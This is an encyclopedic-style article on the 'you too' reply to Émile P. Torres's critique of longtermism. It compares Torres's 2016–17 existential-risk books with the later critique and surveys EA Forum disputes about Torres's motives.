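# The tu quoque reply to Émile P. Torres's critique of longtermism and existential risk studies

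## Torres's critique and the reply that they once believed the same

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about human extinction. In 2016 and 2017, under the name Phil Torres, they published two books on the threats that could cause it. At the time, they belonged to the loose community of scholars and activists who try to reduce such threats. By 2021 they had become one of that community's fiercest critics. Some of the people they criticise have responded by pointing to the earlier work. Philosophers call this kind of reply a tu quoque, Latin for "you too", because the defender replies that the critic does, or once believed, the thing they criticise.

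The dispute starts from existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2002. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Writers interpret the second half of that definition differently. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, takes it to mean "a greatly curtailed future" such as an Orwellian dystopia. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in the book *The Precipice* (2020), writes of the destruction of humanity's potential and leaves the question of what that potential is for to a later period of reflection. Torres reads Bostrom as including any future in which humanity fails to reach technological maturity, even one in which progress levels off. Someone who dreads extinction might well reject Bostrom's definition, so it matters which definition a critic is addressing.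 People who work on these risks usually also accept what may be called the existential-risk framework, the view that existential risks form one category and that reducing them deserves very high priority because of the value of the future.

Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks we now have. Steele recounts in *Longtermism* (2022) that the philosopher William MacAskill coined the name in 2017. It caught on within effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to use evidence and reason to do the most good. EA's members argue with one another mainly on a website called the EA Forum.

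Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a group of movements they criticize: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Brennan describes them, transhumanists want technologies that enhance human beings, extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create posthuman minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalism here means a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning, and has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.

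### Torres's work from 2016 to 2024

*The End*, published in February 2016, covers religious and secular ideas about the end of the world and the dangers of nuclear weapons, biological engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks* followed in October 2017, and a reviewer in the journal *Futures* called it a "current and timely" introduction. Torres later spent a few months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

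Torres's public critique dates from early 2021, when Torres circulated a mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"? The Case Against Longtermism*. Two magazine essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, July) and *Against longtermism* (Aeon, October), brought the critique to a wider readership that year. Salon published another essay in August 2022. Routledge published Torres's scholarly history of the idea of human extinction in 2023, and the journal First Monday published Torres's paper with Gebru on TESCREAL in April 2024.

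### The critique

Much of the argument in Current Affairs is arithmetic. Bostrom calculated that about 10²³ biological humans could exist if we colonised the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, and later estimated that 10⁵⁸ conscious beings might live in computer simulations. If, as total utilitarians hold, we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, then adding happy people makes the world better. Extinction is then bad partly because it prevents future good, over and above any harm in how it happens. This is the further-loss view, and on numbers like Bostrom's the further loss far outweighs everything else.

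A tiny change in the chance of extinction can then outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. Torres quotes a calculation by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that even if "only" 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, reducing near-term extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. (One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10¹⁴ times 10⁻⁸ is a million.) Torres asks the reader to imagine the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces extinction risk by that amount. Torres says that, by their own reasoning, they would have to flip a coin to choose between them.

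Torres's moral objection is that these calculations make disasters that humanity survives look small. Bostrom did write that the worst catastrophes of history, including the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples" in the big picture. Climate change also becomes a lower priority unless there is runaway warming, as Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a large donor to the field, told CNBC in 2020. Torres thinks that very rich people like this doctrine because it excuses them from worrying about poverty and climate change. Torres also fears a worse outcome, as does the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which a government that believed the calculations excused almost any means of creating a universe full of blissful beings. In Aeon, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

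At its strongest, Torres's charge is that longtermism weighs huge, speculative future values on equal terms with actual people, and so gives anyone who trusts the calculation a reason to neglect or harm those people. This is a claim about what longtermism would permit, and the atrocities Torres describes are predictions. The evidence in the Current Affairs article consists largely of quotations from longtermist philosophers and from wealthy people who admire or fund them.

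Torres does not object to caring about future people. They summarize their position as "Care about the long term, I like to say, but don't be a longtermist." In the New Statesman, they wrote that the effects of climate change will last another 10,000 years, or 400 generations, and that the suffering of those generations counts as much as ours. A defender of longtermism therefore gains less by quoting Torres's old statements of concern for future people, since Torres still makes such statements.

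The TESCREAL thesis is broader, and partly historical. Gebru and Torres argue that the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century is the source of the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do more or less anything a human mind can. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power while its leaders talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which developers can write safety protocols. In a Truthdig passage quoted by Mindplex, Torres describes the seven ideologies' shared vision as one of radical abundance, immortality and a "post-human" civilisation of trillions among the stars, with superintelligent AGI as the most direct way there.

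### "Torres used to be one of us"

Torres has been open about their past support for longtermism. In the Aeon essay, Torres wrote as "a former longtermist" and said that four years earlier they had published a whole book arguing for the broad idea, which must be the 2017 book. *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), a post of 24 October on the community site MetaFilter, quoted that sentence in full to introduce the essay. The New Statesman article opens with "I used to be a longtermist." Torres uses this past as a credential, presenting themselves as someone who knows the doctrine from the inside and left it.

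A defender who says "Torres used to be one of us" is stating a fact and may mean little more by it. Concluding that readers can discount the critique requires a further premise, for instance that people who change their minds are unreliable, or that something other than argument changed Torres's mind. The remark and the conclusion are easy to confuse in a quick exchange online, and it would be unfair to attribute the conclusion to everyone who has made the remark.

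The clearest mention of an earlier book comes in an EA Forum thread about the libertarian investor Peter Thiel. On 7 May 2022 a user, DPiepgrass (2022), in *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*, asked about a claim in what they called a misleading editorial by Torres. Torres had written in Current Affairs that Thiel gave "the keynote address" in 2013. The answer was that Thiel was one of four keynote speakers at the EA Summit that year, along with Peter Singer, Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, and the sole keynote speaker in 2014. Torres's claim was therefore roughly right but wrong in the detail.

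DPiepgrass also asked what had turned the person who wrote *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* into "an enemy of EA". Linch, another user, replied within the hour in a comment that received 54 points. Linch's "secondhand impression" was that Torres had come to think people in EA gave too little weight to social justice relative to the overwhelming importance of the far future, and that Torres also felt jilted after EA organisations turned down their job applications. The second claim is a version of the motive charge, which holds that personal setbacks rather than arguments moved Torres to change sides.

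Another participant found the answer very uncharitable. They wrote that plenty of people share the editorial's strong disagreements with longtermism without ever having applied for an EA job. They thought that Linch was "strongly violating the principle of charity", the rule that one should take an opponent's stated reasons at their best, and that denying someone's professed motives "should require extraordinary proof". The comment got downvotes and several replies. Linch said that both the question and the answer were about Torres in particular. Someone else pointed out that many in the community knew Torres's conduct at first hand. A third person replied that deception is so common that demanding extraordinary evidence of it would leave too much of it undetected. After reading older threads, the objector conceded that their own tone should have been milder. They had known nothing about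 Torres beforehand, so their objection was one of principle. As such it seems sound, because although Linch's first reason was an intellectual one, the second gives readers a reason to skip the argument.

Torres could not answer on the Forum because its moderators had banned Torres for a year in 2021, for rudeness and for repeatedly accusing another user of lying. The ban had five days left. The moderators said it was unrelated to Torres's academic work.

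No one in this exchange argues that the critique must be wrong because its author once believed otherwise. DPiepgrass asked what caused the change, and separately objected to the editorial's content. For example, they thought it was a cheat to tie longtermists to "a Trump supporter in 2013", two years before Trump ran for president.

### A complaint about double standards

Something closer to a real tu quoque had appeared a year earlier, in the Forum comments on Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). The post itself replies to the mini-book and keeps to its arguments. In the comments, readers discussed a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because it has larger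 knock-on effects. Torres had connected the passage with white supremacy, in a sense of that term taken from legal scholarship.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a co-director of CSER, defended Beckstead's paragraph as abstract philosophy taken out of context, then criticised Torres's earlier writing. In a November 2015 article on apocalyptic terrorism in h+ Magazine, Torres had cited a forecast of 2.76 billion Muslims by 2050 and written that if even 1 per cent of them held "active apocalyptic" views, there would be 27.6 million such people, far more than the number on active duty in the US military. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the reasoning nonsense and fear-mongering, and considered it much more significant racism than anything in Beckstead's paragraph. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that Torres had never scrutinised their own work anything like as closely as Beckstead's.

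This is a fairly pure "you too" reply. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint is that a critic who reads one paragraph of someone else's thesis so harshly should, in fairness, read their own old articles the same way. The reply has nothing to do with the two books, since the 2015 article predates both and is about terrorism. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not infer that Torres's critique of longtermism therefore fails, and in the same comment credited Torres with more nuanced views on Islam in later years. Another comment in the thread says there are valid arguments against longtermism.

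### How common the reply is

Explicit uses of the earlier books are rare and appear mostly in comments and asides rather than in extended defenses. The reply may be more common on social media or in conversation, which are less well recorded. The Forum post about the Salon essay, *Thoughts on Émile P. Torres’ new article, ‘Understanding “longtermism”’*, came from a reader who knew none of Torres's work, suspected that many of the quotations were out of context, and asked others for the best version of the criticism. A Forum post on the Aeon essay complained that Torres had mistaken one brand of technological utopianism for longtermism as a whole.

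The published replies to the TESCREAL thesis also make little use of Torres's past views. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. That objection does not depend on whether Torres wrote about existential risk before 2021. Brennan mentions that Torres was once a longtermist philosopher and came to think the ideology did great harm, but draws no conclusion from it. Brennan's own tu quoque argument concerns Torres's present views. Torres attacks utopian thinking and, on Brennan's reading, also engages in it, with a utopia of lower birth rates and no economic growth.

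Belfield's short 2021 post and Avital Balwit's long *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* (December 2021) address Torres's criticisms one by one. Both argue about what longtermism does and does not commit a person to.

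## What the earlier books say, compared with the later critique

The "you too" reply depends on the claim that Torres's early books defended what Torres now attacks. That claim is largely true of the 2017 book but less true of the 2016 book, a survey of ways the world might end, in which Torres was particularly interested in religious extremists.

### *The End* (2016)

Torres thought that researchers had studied dangerous technologies but neglected the people who might want to use them, so *The End* discusses apocalyptic movements at length. *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016), an announcement from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), includes praise from James Hughes, who later criticized the TESCREAL thesis.

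Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (January 2015) is the clearest statement of what Torres then meant by "existential risk", and it refers readers to the forthcoming book for more. Some researchers used the term only for the extinction of our species, whereas Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its "potential". Torres objected that no facts could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist might measure it by economic growth and progress towards posthumanity, while an anarcho-primitivist might think we would fulfil it by going back to hunting and gathering.

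Torres also had a counterexample to each usage. In one, we evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but the outcome "looks positively desirable". In the other, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a supercomputer, and its copies become superintelligent, kill everyone and colonise the cosmos. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential, so under Bostrom's wording this is not an existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively proposed a definition that covers any global, terminal catastrophe with effects on all later generations, where the victims are our present population or "any future population that we care about". In an article on terrorism from about the same time, Torres called one half of Bostrom's definition "existential risks" and the other "stagnation risks",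 as Torres explained on the EA Forum under the username philosophytorres.

In 2015, a year before *The End* came out, Torres was already unhappy with the word "potential" but treated it as a problem to fix, and called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* excellent. By the time Torres replied to Balwit's December 2021 essay, the objection had become a moral one. Torres called Bostrom's definition "outrageous" because it puts a nuclear war in which 9 billion people starve in the same category as 800 million years of good lives at roughly today's level of technology.

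Torres gave several reasons for fearing extinction in interviews about the book. In Religion Dispatches' *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes*, Torres said that everything we value in civilisation depends on avoiding a grand catastrophe. In INDY Week's *The End* (March 2016), they said that even a very small probability could be a significant risk if the consequences were massive, and that a future that would look utopian to us was quite possible. In *Existential Risks to Humanity*, Torres told the podcast hosts Gilliland and Ivanova that apocalyptic terrorists could cause profound suffering and keep us from achieving indefinite lifespans and eliminating disease.

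In 2016, Torres thus argued partly from the good things that extinction would prevent, and to that extent held a further-loss view. But interview answers are weaker evidence than a printed argument, and these contain nothing like Bostrom's multiplication of future lives. Torres told Religion Dispatches that they would not have a child, and that people could legitimately ask whether it is right to create someone who will suffer and eventually die. That remark is hard to reconcile with the total utilitarian's wish for more happy people.

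Torres mostly favoured creating posthumans and expanding into space. When the podcast hosts asked how humanity could protect itself, Torres named three long-term strategies. Colonies on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth, a friendly superintelligence could guide us past dangers, and technological enhancement could make people more rational. "Perhaps it's the case that to survive we need to go extinct", Torres said, meaning that more responsible posthumans might replace us. Torres insisted that enhancement must be voluntary and conceded that it could backfire, since "an enhanced Hitler could be absolutely horrific".

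Torres argued for posthumans mostly on safety grounds, because they might be less likely to destroy the world, whereas the later critique targets people who want posthumans for the value they would contain. Torres also told Religion Dispatches that they had at first found transhumanism "really unappealing", with "a lot of hints of religion in it".

Torres told Gilliland and Ivanova that AI was probably the greatest long-term threat. Torres also said that limiting climate change and biodiversity loss was "one of the best things we could be doing right now", because these problems would make wars and terrorism more likely. Speaking to INDY Week and Religion Dispatches, Torres asked for more attention to these dangers, but did not claim that existential risk should come before poverty or disease.

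### *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017)

The second book comes much closer to the existential-risk framework. According to the library catalogue, *Morality, foresight, and human flourishing* argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe "should be among our highest moral priorities". That is a strong claim, though weaker than Bostrom's remark that for standard utilitarians existential risk should be priorities one to four. It also fits Torres's description in Aeon of a whole book defending the broad longtermist idea.

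In *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, Steven Umbrello (2018) describes the book as a primer for students and new scholars, but also praises Torres for making it easy to tell the author's own claims from the supporting material. This suggests that the book does more than report what other people think. Umbrello's main complaint is that Torres uses the loaded word "posthuman" throughout in the transhumanist sense. Umbrello says little about why extinction would be bad.

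*The case for radically enhancing humanity*, which Torres adapted from the book for Slate in 2018, says more on that point. Torres opens by claiming that this century may be the most dangerous in our history, then quotes Martin Rees, a cofounder of CSER, who thought that what happens on Earth this century could decide between a near eternity of ever more complex life and a universe of "nothing but base matter". "Given these stakes", Torres continues, some scholars think that direct work on existential risks is the best way to secure a good future. This is a further-loss argument because the stakes are so high due to the size of the lost future. Rees worries about "life's potential" and its "human and posthuman future", a phrase Torres repeats without the doubts of 2015.

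The article then considers whether smarter people would be less likely to destroy themselves. One proposal is iterated embryo selection, in which scientists would turn embryonic stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine them, keep the embryos with the most desirable genomes, and repeat the process with stem cells from those embryos. Bostrom and Carl Shulman calculated that choosing one embryo in ten, ten times over, could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Torres called the technique "a kind of eugenics but without the profoundly immoral consequences of violating people's autonomy". This is one of the strongest lines a defender could quote against Torres, because Gebru and Torres later traced the race to build AGI back to eugenics.

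Torres had reservations about enhancement, however. They thought a cleverer population would probably cause fewer accidental disasters, but that higher intelligence could make malicious people more dangerous (Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a Harvard-educated mathematician) and bring dangerous technologies sooner. Torres judged enhancement a "mixed bag" against terrorism and a partial solution to error, and thought our situation dire enough to consider even ideas that sound like science fiction.

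The article also draws on Beckstead, whose comparison of lives in rich and poor countries Torres would later call "truly terrible" in the reply to Balwit. Torres took from Beckstead the idea that broad, indirect work can shape the far future, and suggested that lifting people out of poverty in the developing world might produce a new generation of philosophers and scientists who find new ways to reduce existential risk. Beckstead's example favours the rich and Torres's favours the poor, but both writers value helping living people partly for its effects on the distant future, which is the kind of reasoning Torres later objected to.

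### Torres's present view of extinction

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) begins its argument by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process, including any suffering and early deaths, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards, when there are no more people. The article applies a scheme that Torres worked out in the book *Human Extinction*.

Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. Those who hold an equivalence view think extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad as well. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than our continued existence, although most of them reject violent ways of bringing it about.

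The difference is clear in a case without violence, where everyone freely decides not to have children and humanity dies out. On an equivalence view, nothing bad need have happened, but the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

The views also differ about a disaster in which more and more people die over a week until no one is left. On both views, the badness rises with the number of deaths. On an equivalence view it levels off when the last person dies, while on a further-loss view it jumps at that point, because the whole future is lost too. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the jump was so large that the difference between 99 per cent and 100 per cent of humanity dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying.

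Torres now holds an equivalence view, and writes of "equivalence theorists like me". On this view, a superintelligence that killed everyone would still be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would have the highest possible death toll. The fact that 10⁵⁸ digital people would never exist would not make it any worse.

Torres's reply to Balwit applies the same view to a milder case. Balwit had asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turned out to be sterile, and thought there would be some extra badness in nobody being around to enjoy life. Torres answered, "No, there wouldn't", and asked whether anyone mourns Jack, a man who could have been born two decades ago but never was.

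This is a bigger change than giving up Bostrom's arithmetic would have required, because many further-loss views don't involve adding up happy lives. Torres's examples include the thought that extinction would leave our scientific theories unfinished, and Hans Jonas's view that without human beings there would be no moral responsibility in the world. Someone could reject total utilitarianism and still think, as Torres did in 2016, that extinction would be worse because a marvellous future would be lost.

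| | *The End* and related articles and interviews (2015–16) | *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* and the Slate adaptation (2017–18) | Later position (2021–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of existential risk | Bostrom's "potential" is unclear and needs repair | Covers the loss of a "human and posthuman future" | Bostrom's definition is morally outrageous |
| Why extinction would be bad | Suffering, and the loss of a possibly wonderful future | Mainly the size of the future at stake | Only the harm involved in going extinct |
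| Posthumans and space | Possible routes to safety, with reservations | Worth considering, with mixed effects | Rejected as goals, and space is no escape |
| Priority of reducing the risk | Deserves more attention, with climate change among the urgent tasks | "Among our highest moral priorities" | Still urgent, but not for the sake of possible people |

### What stayed the same

Torres still worried about extinction. In the reply to Balwit, they put the probability of human extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent and expected it to keep rising. Ord's estimate, which Belfield cites in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, is one in six for existential catastrophes of every kind. Torres was therefore at least roughly as pessimistic as the best-known longtermist writer on the subject. Torres also still thought the main danger comes from our own technology and that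 nature is a minor threat.

Torres considered climate change a serious concern both before and after the break. In the podcast interview, Torres already held that it deserves urgent action even if it is unlikely to kill everyone, and much of Torres's complaint against longtermism is that it ranks such disasters too low. The comparison with religion also goes back to 2016, when Torres told Religion Dispatches that Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a technological Singularity were "pretty close to some Christian ideas". Five years later, Torres told EA Forum readers that transhumanists, like many religious traditions, see our world as fallen.

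Torres did change their mind about technology. In 2016 they called moratoria "totally unfeasible" and thought we should accept what looked inevitable. Belfield reports that in the 2021 mini-book, Torres called it "nuts" to keep developing technology as a defence against natural risks when longtermists themselves think those risks are tiny. One reader of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, Torres's Forum post announcing the mini-book, thought with low confidence that Torres wanted a return to pre-industrial technology. Torres once called AI probably the greatest long-term threat, but is now "quite skeptical" of people who expect it to kill everyone.

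### A gradual break

Torres's first public disagreement with a central longtermist hope was about space. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concluded that the probability of human annihilation could rise in a colonised universe. In a longer article in *Futures* that year, Torres reassessed Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres used theories of war and international relations to argue that colonisation could bring catastrophic conflicts and vastly increase suffering. Torres concluded that the longer we delayed colonisation, the better.

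The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture was "largely flawed and unpersuasive", and that sceptics like Torres might delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Torres was therefore already arguing with believers in a cosmic future three years before the essays in Current Affairs and Aeon. The argument still belonged to the field, because both sides weighed huge consequences in the far future and disagreed about whether they would be good or bad.

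The mini-book of early 2021 was far more hostile, but its stated aim was reform. Torres announced it as a critique of longtermism "of the Bostrom / Toby Ord variety", and told Forum readers that the target was "Bostromism", a combination of total utilitarianism and transhumanism. The book ends with the hope that it will "help rehabilitate" longtermism and with it the study of existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who quoted that line in the comments on *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, thought such a polemical book would undermine its own aim. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that some people had worked with Torres to put parts of the critique more constructively, and mentioned papers by Torres and SJ Beard. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, the first transhumanist and the second longtermist.

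Torres had still not settled on a label when replying to Balwit. Torres writes, "I would refer to myself as a 'longtermist'", but not the kind whose principles could justify a nuclear attack on Germany. Later in the reply, Torres says they are not a longtermist, because it would be wrong to kill one actual person so that five possible people can be born. The two statements are compatible if "longtermist" means someone who cares about the distant future in the first and a follower of Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill in the second. Quoting either statement alone could easily misrepresent Torres.

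The word TESCREAL did not exist when the early books appeared, so Torres cannot have defended the seven ideologies under that name or as the single bundle that Gebru and Torres described in 2023. A defender can fairly say that Torres once took transhumanist enhancement and friendly superintelligence seriously as ways to make humanity safer, and by 2017 had also made the broad longtermist case.

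## Torres's account of the change, and the rival account

Torres has explained the change of mind in interviews, newsletter articles and one long footnote, usually in a sentence or two. The explanations give consistent reasons but are rather imprecise about the dates. Some people in EA say instead that the disappointment came before the arguments.

### The reasons Torres gives

In May 2023, Current Affairs published *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, an interview in which Torres explained the reasons to the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson. Robinson said a convinced longtermist would object that Torres had shown where the premises lead but not which premise is false. Torres replied that we are "clueless" about the far future. Predictions people made in the 1950s about 2023 now make us laugh, Torres argued, so it is better to work on problems we understand,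 such as poverty and climate change, than on the world a million years from now. Torres also rejected the further-loss view of extinction, tracing it to utilitarianism. Utilitarians, Torres said, treat people as containers for value, and so see no intrinsic difference between the sudden death of a happy person and the failure to create one.

Earlier in the conversation Torres raised a different worry, that believers might resort to violence. Many movements in history have started wars or taken up terrorism because they expected a future of astronomical or infinite value. This reason fits Torres's earlier work, since *The End* had discussed apocalyptic movements at length. Someone who had spent years reading about such movements could naturally come to see a secular version of them in plans for a posthuman civilisation. The cluelessness argument fits less well and probably came later, because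 as late as 2018 Torres was forecasting wars between space colonies, which would be odd for someone who thought we know nothing about the far future.

Torres did not tell Robinson when or how they came to hold these views. These were Torres's reasons in 2023, and some of them may have mattered little to Torres in 2019.

One doubt does seem to go back further. In *Highway to Hell*, an episode of Population Balance's podcast, Torres said they were "very aware of" an irony while still contributing to the longtermist literature. Longtermists agree that technology has created most of the danger we are in, yet they expect more technology to get us out of it. One popular remedy for having too little wisdom for our powers, for example, is to re-engineer ourselves to be wiser. The 2018 Slate article, which gave a mixed verdict on cognitive enhancement, partly supports Torres's account.

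By June 2024 Torres's explanation had become shorter and harsher. In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, a long reply to a pseudonymous attack, Torres says they left because they came to believe that the ideologies of EA and longtermism were "toxic, very dangerous, and built on flawed philosophical foundations".

### When it happened

In 2019 Torres spent several months at CSER as a visiting scholar. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recalls that a colleague there called effective altruism "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but writes that "just a few months later, I was basically on board". About six weeks after that article, Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, wrote that they had been an active member of "the TESCREAL movement" from 2009 to 2019. Together, the two statements place the change in 2019 or early 2020.

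The article with the story about the colleague also lists EA's faults, beginning with the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whom MacAskill had encouraged to get rich in order to give the money away. That fraud became public in 2022, so it may have hardened Torres's opinion but cannot have formed it three years earlier. The colleague's remark suggests a more ordinary influence, since Torres was working alongside at least one person who already detested EA, and people often pick up opinions from colleagues.

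Other statements suggest that 2019 was a less clean break. In the mini-book of early 2021, Torres hoped to rehabilitate longtermism, and in the reply to Balwit's essay of December 2021 Torres still accepted the word "longtermist" in one sense. Perhaps Torres gave up on EA as a movement first and on longtermism as a doctrine more slowly. But the published criticism came in the opposite order. Torres attacked longtermism in 2021 and began a series of articles against EA only in August 2022, when MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out.

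In the 2024 article, Torres dates their first published critique of longtermism to 19 October 2021, when the Aeon essay appeared. But the Current Affairs essay had come out in July, and the mini-book had been circulating since early that year. Torres mentions the mini-book in a footnote to the same article, so they were not hiding it, but the slip is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single date.

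According to the footnote, the mini-book grew out of an article Torres had been writing with Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, and Carla Zoe Cremer. Torres considered the draft nearly finished when the three ended the collaboration. Torres published their own share as the mini-book and later based the Aeon essay on it, while Cremer and Kemp completely rewrote theirs and released it as *Democratising Risk*. Torres was therefore developing the case against longtermism with two other researchers in the field, who went on to publish their own criticisms.

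### The past as a credential

*The Media Is Failing Us*, a plea to journalists, opens with Torres's qualifications. These include ten years in the movement, sixth place in a 2023 ranking of the most prolific contributors to the existential-risk literature, meetings with many of the field's leading figures, and a friendship with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a graduate student and now a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Torres says the list is meant only to show "direct and extensive knowledge of this community".

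Journalists have good reason to take Torres's past in the field seriously when they want to know what people there believed and said to one another before 2019. It is less useful for learning what has happened since. Questions about that past are also fair, because Torres has offered it as evidence.

Torres adds a stronger claim, that the worldview set out in the article "is what I believed when I was a member". The article describes existential risk as essentially anything that would prevent a "cosmic posthuman utopia". Yet in January 2015, about halfway through the ten years, Torres was already objecting in print to Bostrom's use of the word "potential". Either Torres believed more than they wrote, or they now describe their earlier belief as more wholehearted than it was, as people often do when recounting a conversion. A defender who says that Torres once believed in the cosmic utopia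 can now quote Torres in support, although the early texts support only a weaker claim.

The starting date also needs some interpretation. The name "longtermism" dates from 2017, and Torres told Population Balance that the first EA organisation was founded around 2009. So anyone who was a member in 2009 must have belonged mainly to the older, transhumanist side of what Torres now calls a single movement.

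### Disappointment as the explanation

On the rival account, Torres turned against EA because EA had rejected Torres. Linch's comment about rejected job applications gave no employer or date, and Linch called it a second-hand impression. John Halstead, a researcher who has worked for MacAskill, had made a blunter claim in March 2021, in the Forum comments on Belfield's reply to the mini-book. He wrote that Torres's arguments were not sincere and came from "personal vendettas against certain people", a charge that Torres quotes and calls false. Halstead argued that many of Torres's former colleagues at CSER were also longtermists, and that Torres did not target them because they had not slighted Torres. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, but stressed that this was a personal impression.

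Torres's choice of targets is weak evidence that a grudge caused the change of mind. Bostrom, Ord, Greaves, MacAskill and Beckstead wrote many of the texts that define longtermism, so a critic with no grudge would probably start with them. Even if a grudge influenced whom Torres names, it might not be why Torres stopped believing in longtermism. A Forum moderator criticized Halstead for making such claims without evidence, but added that Halstead had since supplied some in private and that the claims were broadly correct. But Halstead described this evidence as concerning Torres's dealings with him. It may have no bearing on Torres's change of mind, and the public cannot check whether it does.

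The most ambitious version of the rival account comes from the article that Torres was answering in 2024. Someone using the name Mark Fuentes published it in November 2022, and an anonymous user reposted it on the EA Forum in May 2024. Fuentes sees a pattern in several of Torres's breaks with people and communities. Each time, Fuentes claims, Torres felt rejected because of a refused job, a podcast invitation that never came or a cancelled book project, and then justified the resentment by deciding that the people concerned had been dangerous all along. Fuentes makes this claim in a parenthesis and leaves the details to a possible later article. Readers can't check the pattern, because Fuentes doesn't identify the job, podcast or book.

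Torres replies, "I have never felt rejected by the EA community," and cites a list of invitations as evidence. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, invited Torres to give a talk and paid for their housing. That year Torres also spent four or five weeks at an invitation-only workshop in Gothenburg, along with Häggström and the economist Robin Hanson. The visit to CSER followed in 2019, and Torres also wrote papers with people from several of the field's institutes. Torres says the community was "quite good to me, an independent scholar at the time".

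This is decent evidence that the field was still welcoming Torres in the year they say they changed their mind. It does not refute the narrower claim about jobs, because the footnote does not mention applications, and an institute can invite people to give talks and still reject their applications.

The same footnote contains a reply to the charge about the New Atheists, a movement of outspoken critics of religion to which Torres also once belonged. Leading atheists had endorsed Torres's books, and Torres says they themselves left the movement over racism, sexism and hostility to gay and trans people. That break came in the later 2010s, not long before the one with EA. Linch's first explanation, often overlooked in favor of the second, was that Torres had come to think EA gave too little weight to social justice. If Torres's politics were changing in those years, that could explain both breaks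 without a rejection.

Several Forum readers objected to the motive charge or to how people used it. The user who found Linch's answer uncharitable in 2022 did not think that most people with similar objections were bitter over rejections from EA jobs. When the Fuentes article reappeared in 2024, a philosopher wrote that personal criticism of Torres should not substitute for engaging with Torres's criticism. Another user replied that Torres had been hostile enough to EA to make the substitution fair. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a community member and no admirer of Torres, doubted that the pseudonymous author was the disinterested outsider they claimed to be. He expected much of the content to be valid, but found it harder to take at face value because the author might have picked the examples to do damage.

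### What testimony and timing can show

Torres is the best witness to some of this. Nobody else can report what Torres found persuasive in 2019, and people tend to remember a striking remark from a colleague. But people are much worse at telling which of several influences moved them. Someone who leaves a movement after a quarrel, a refused application and a disturbing book will be inclined to remember the book as the reason. Even if Torres is sincere, the account may be incomplete. Halstead and the pseudonymous author are in a weaker position, however, because they are inferring a feeling that Torres denies having had.

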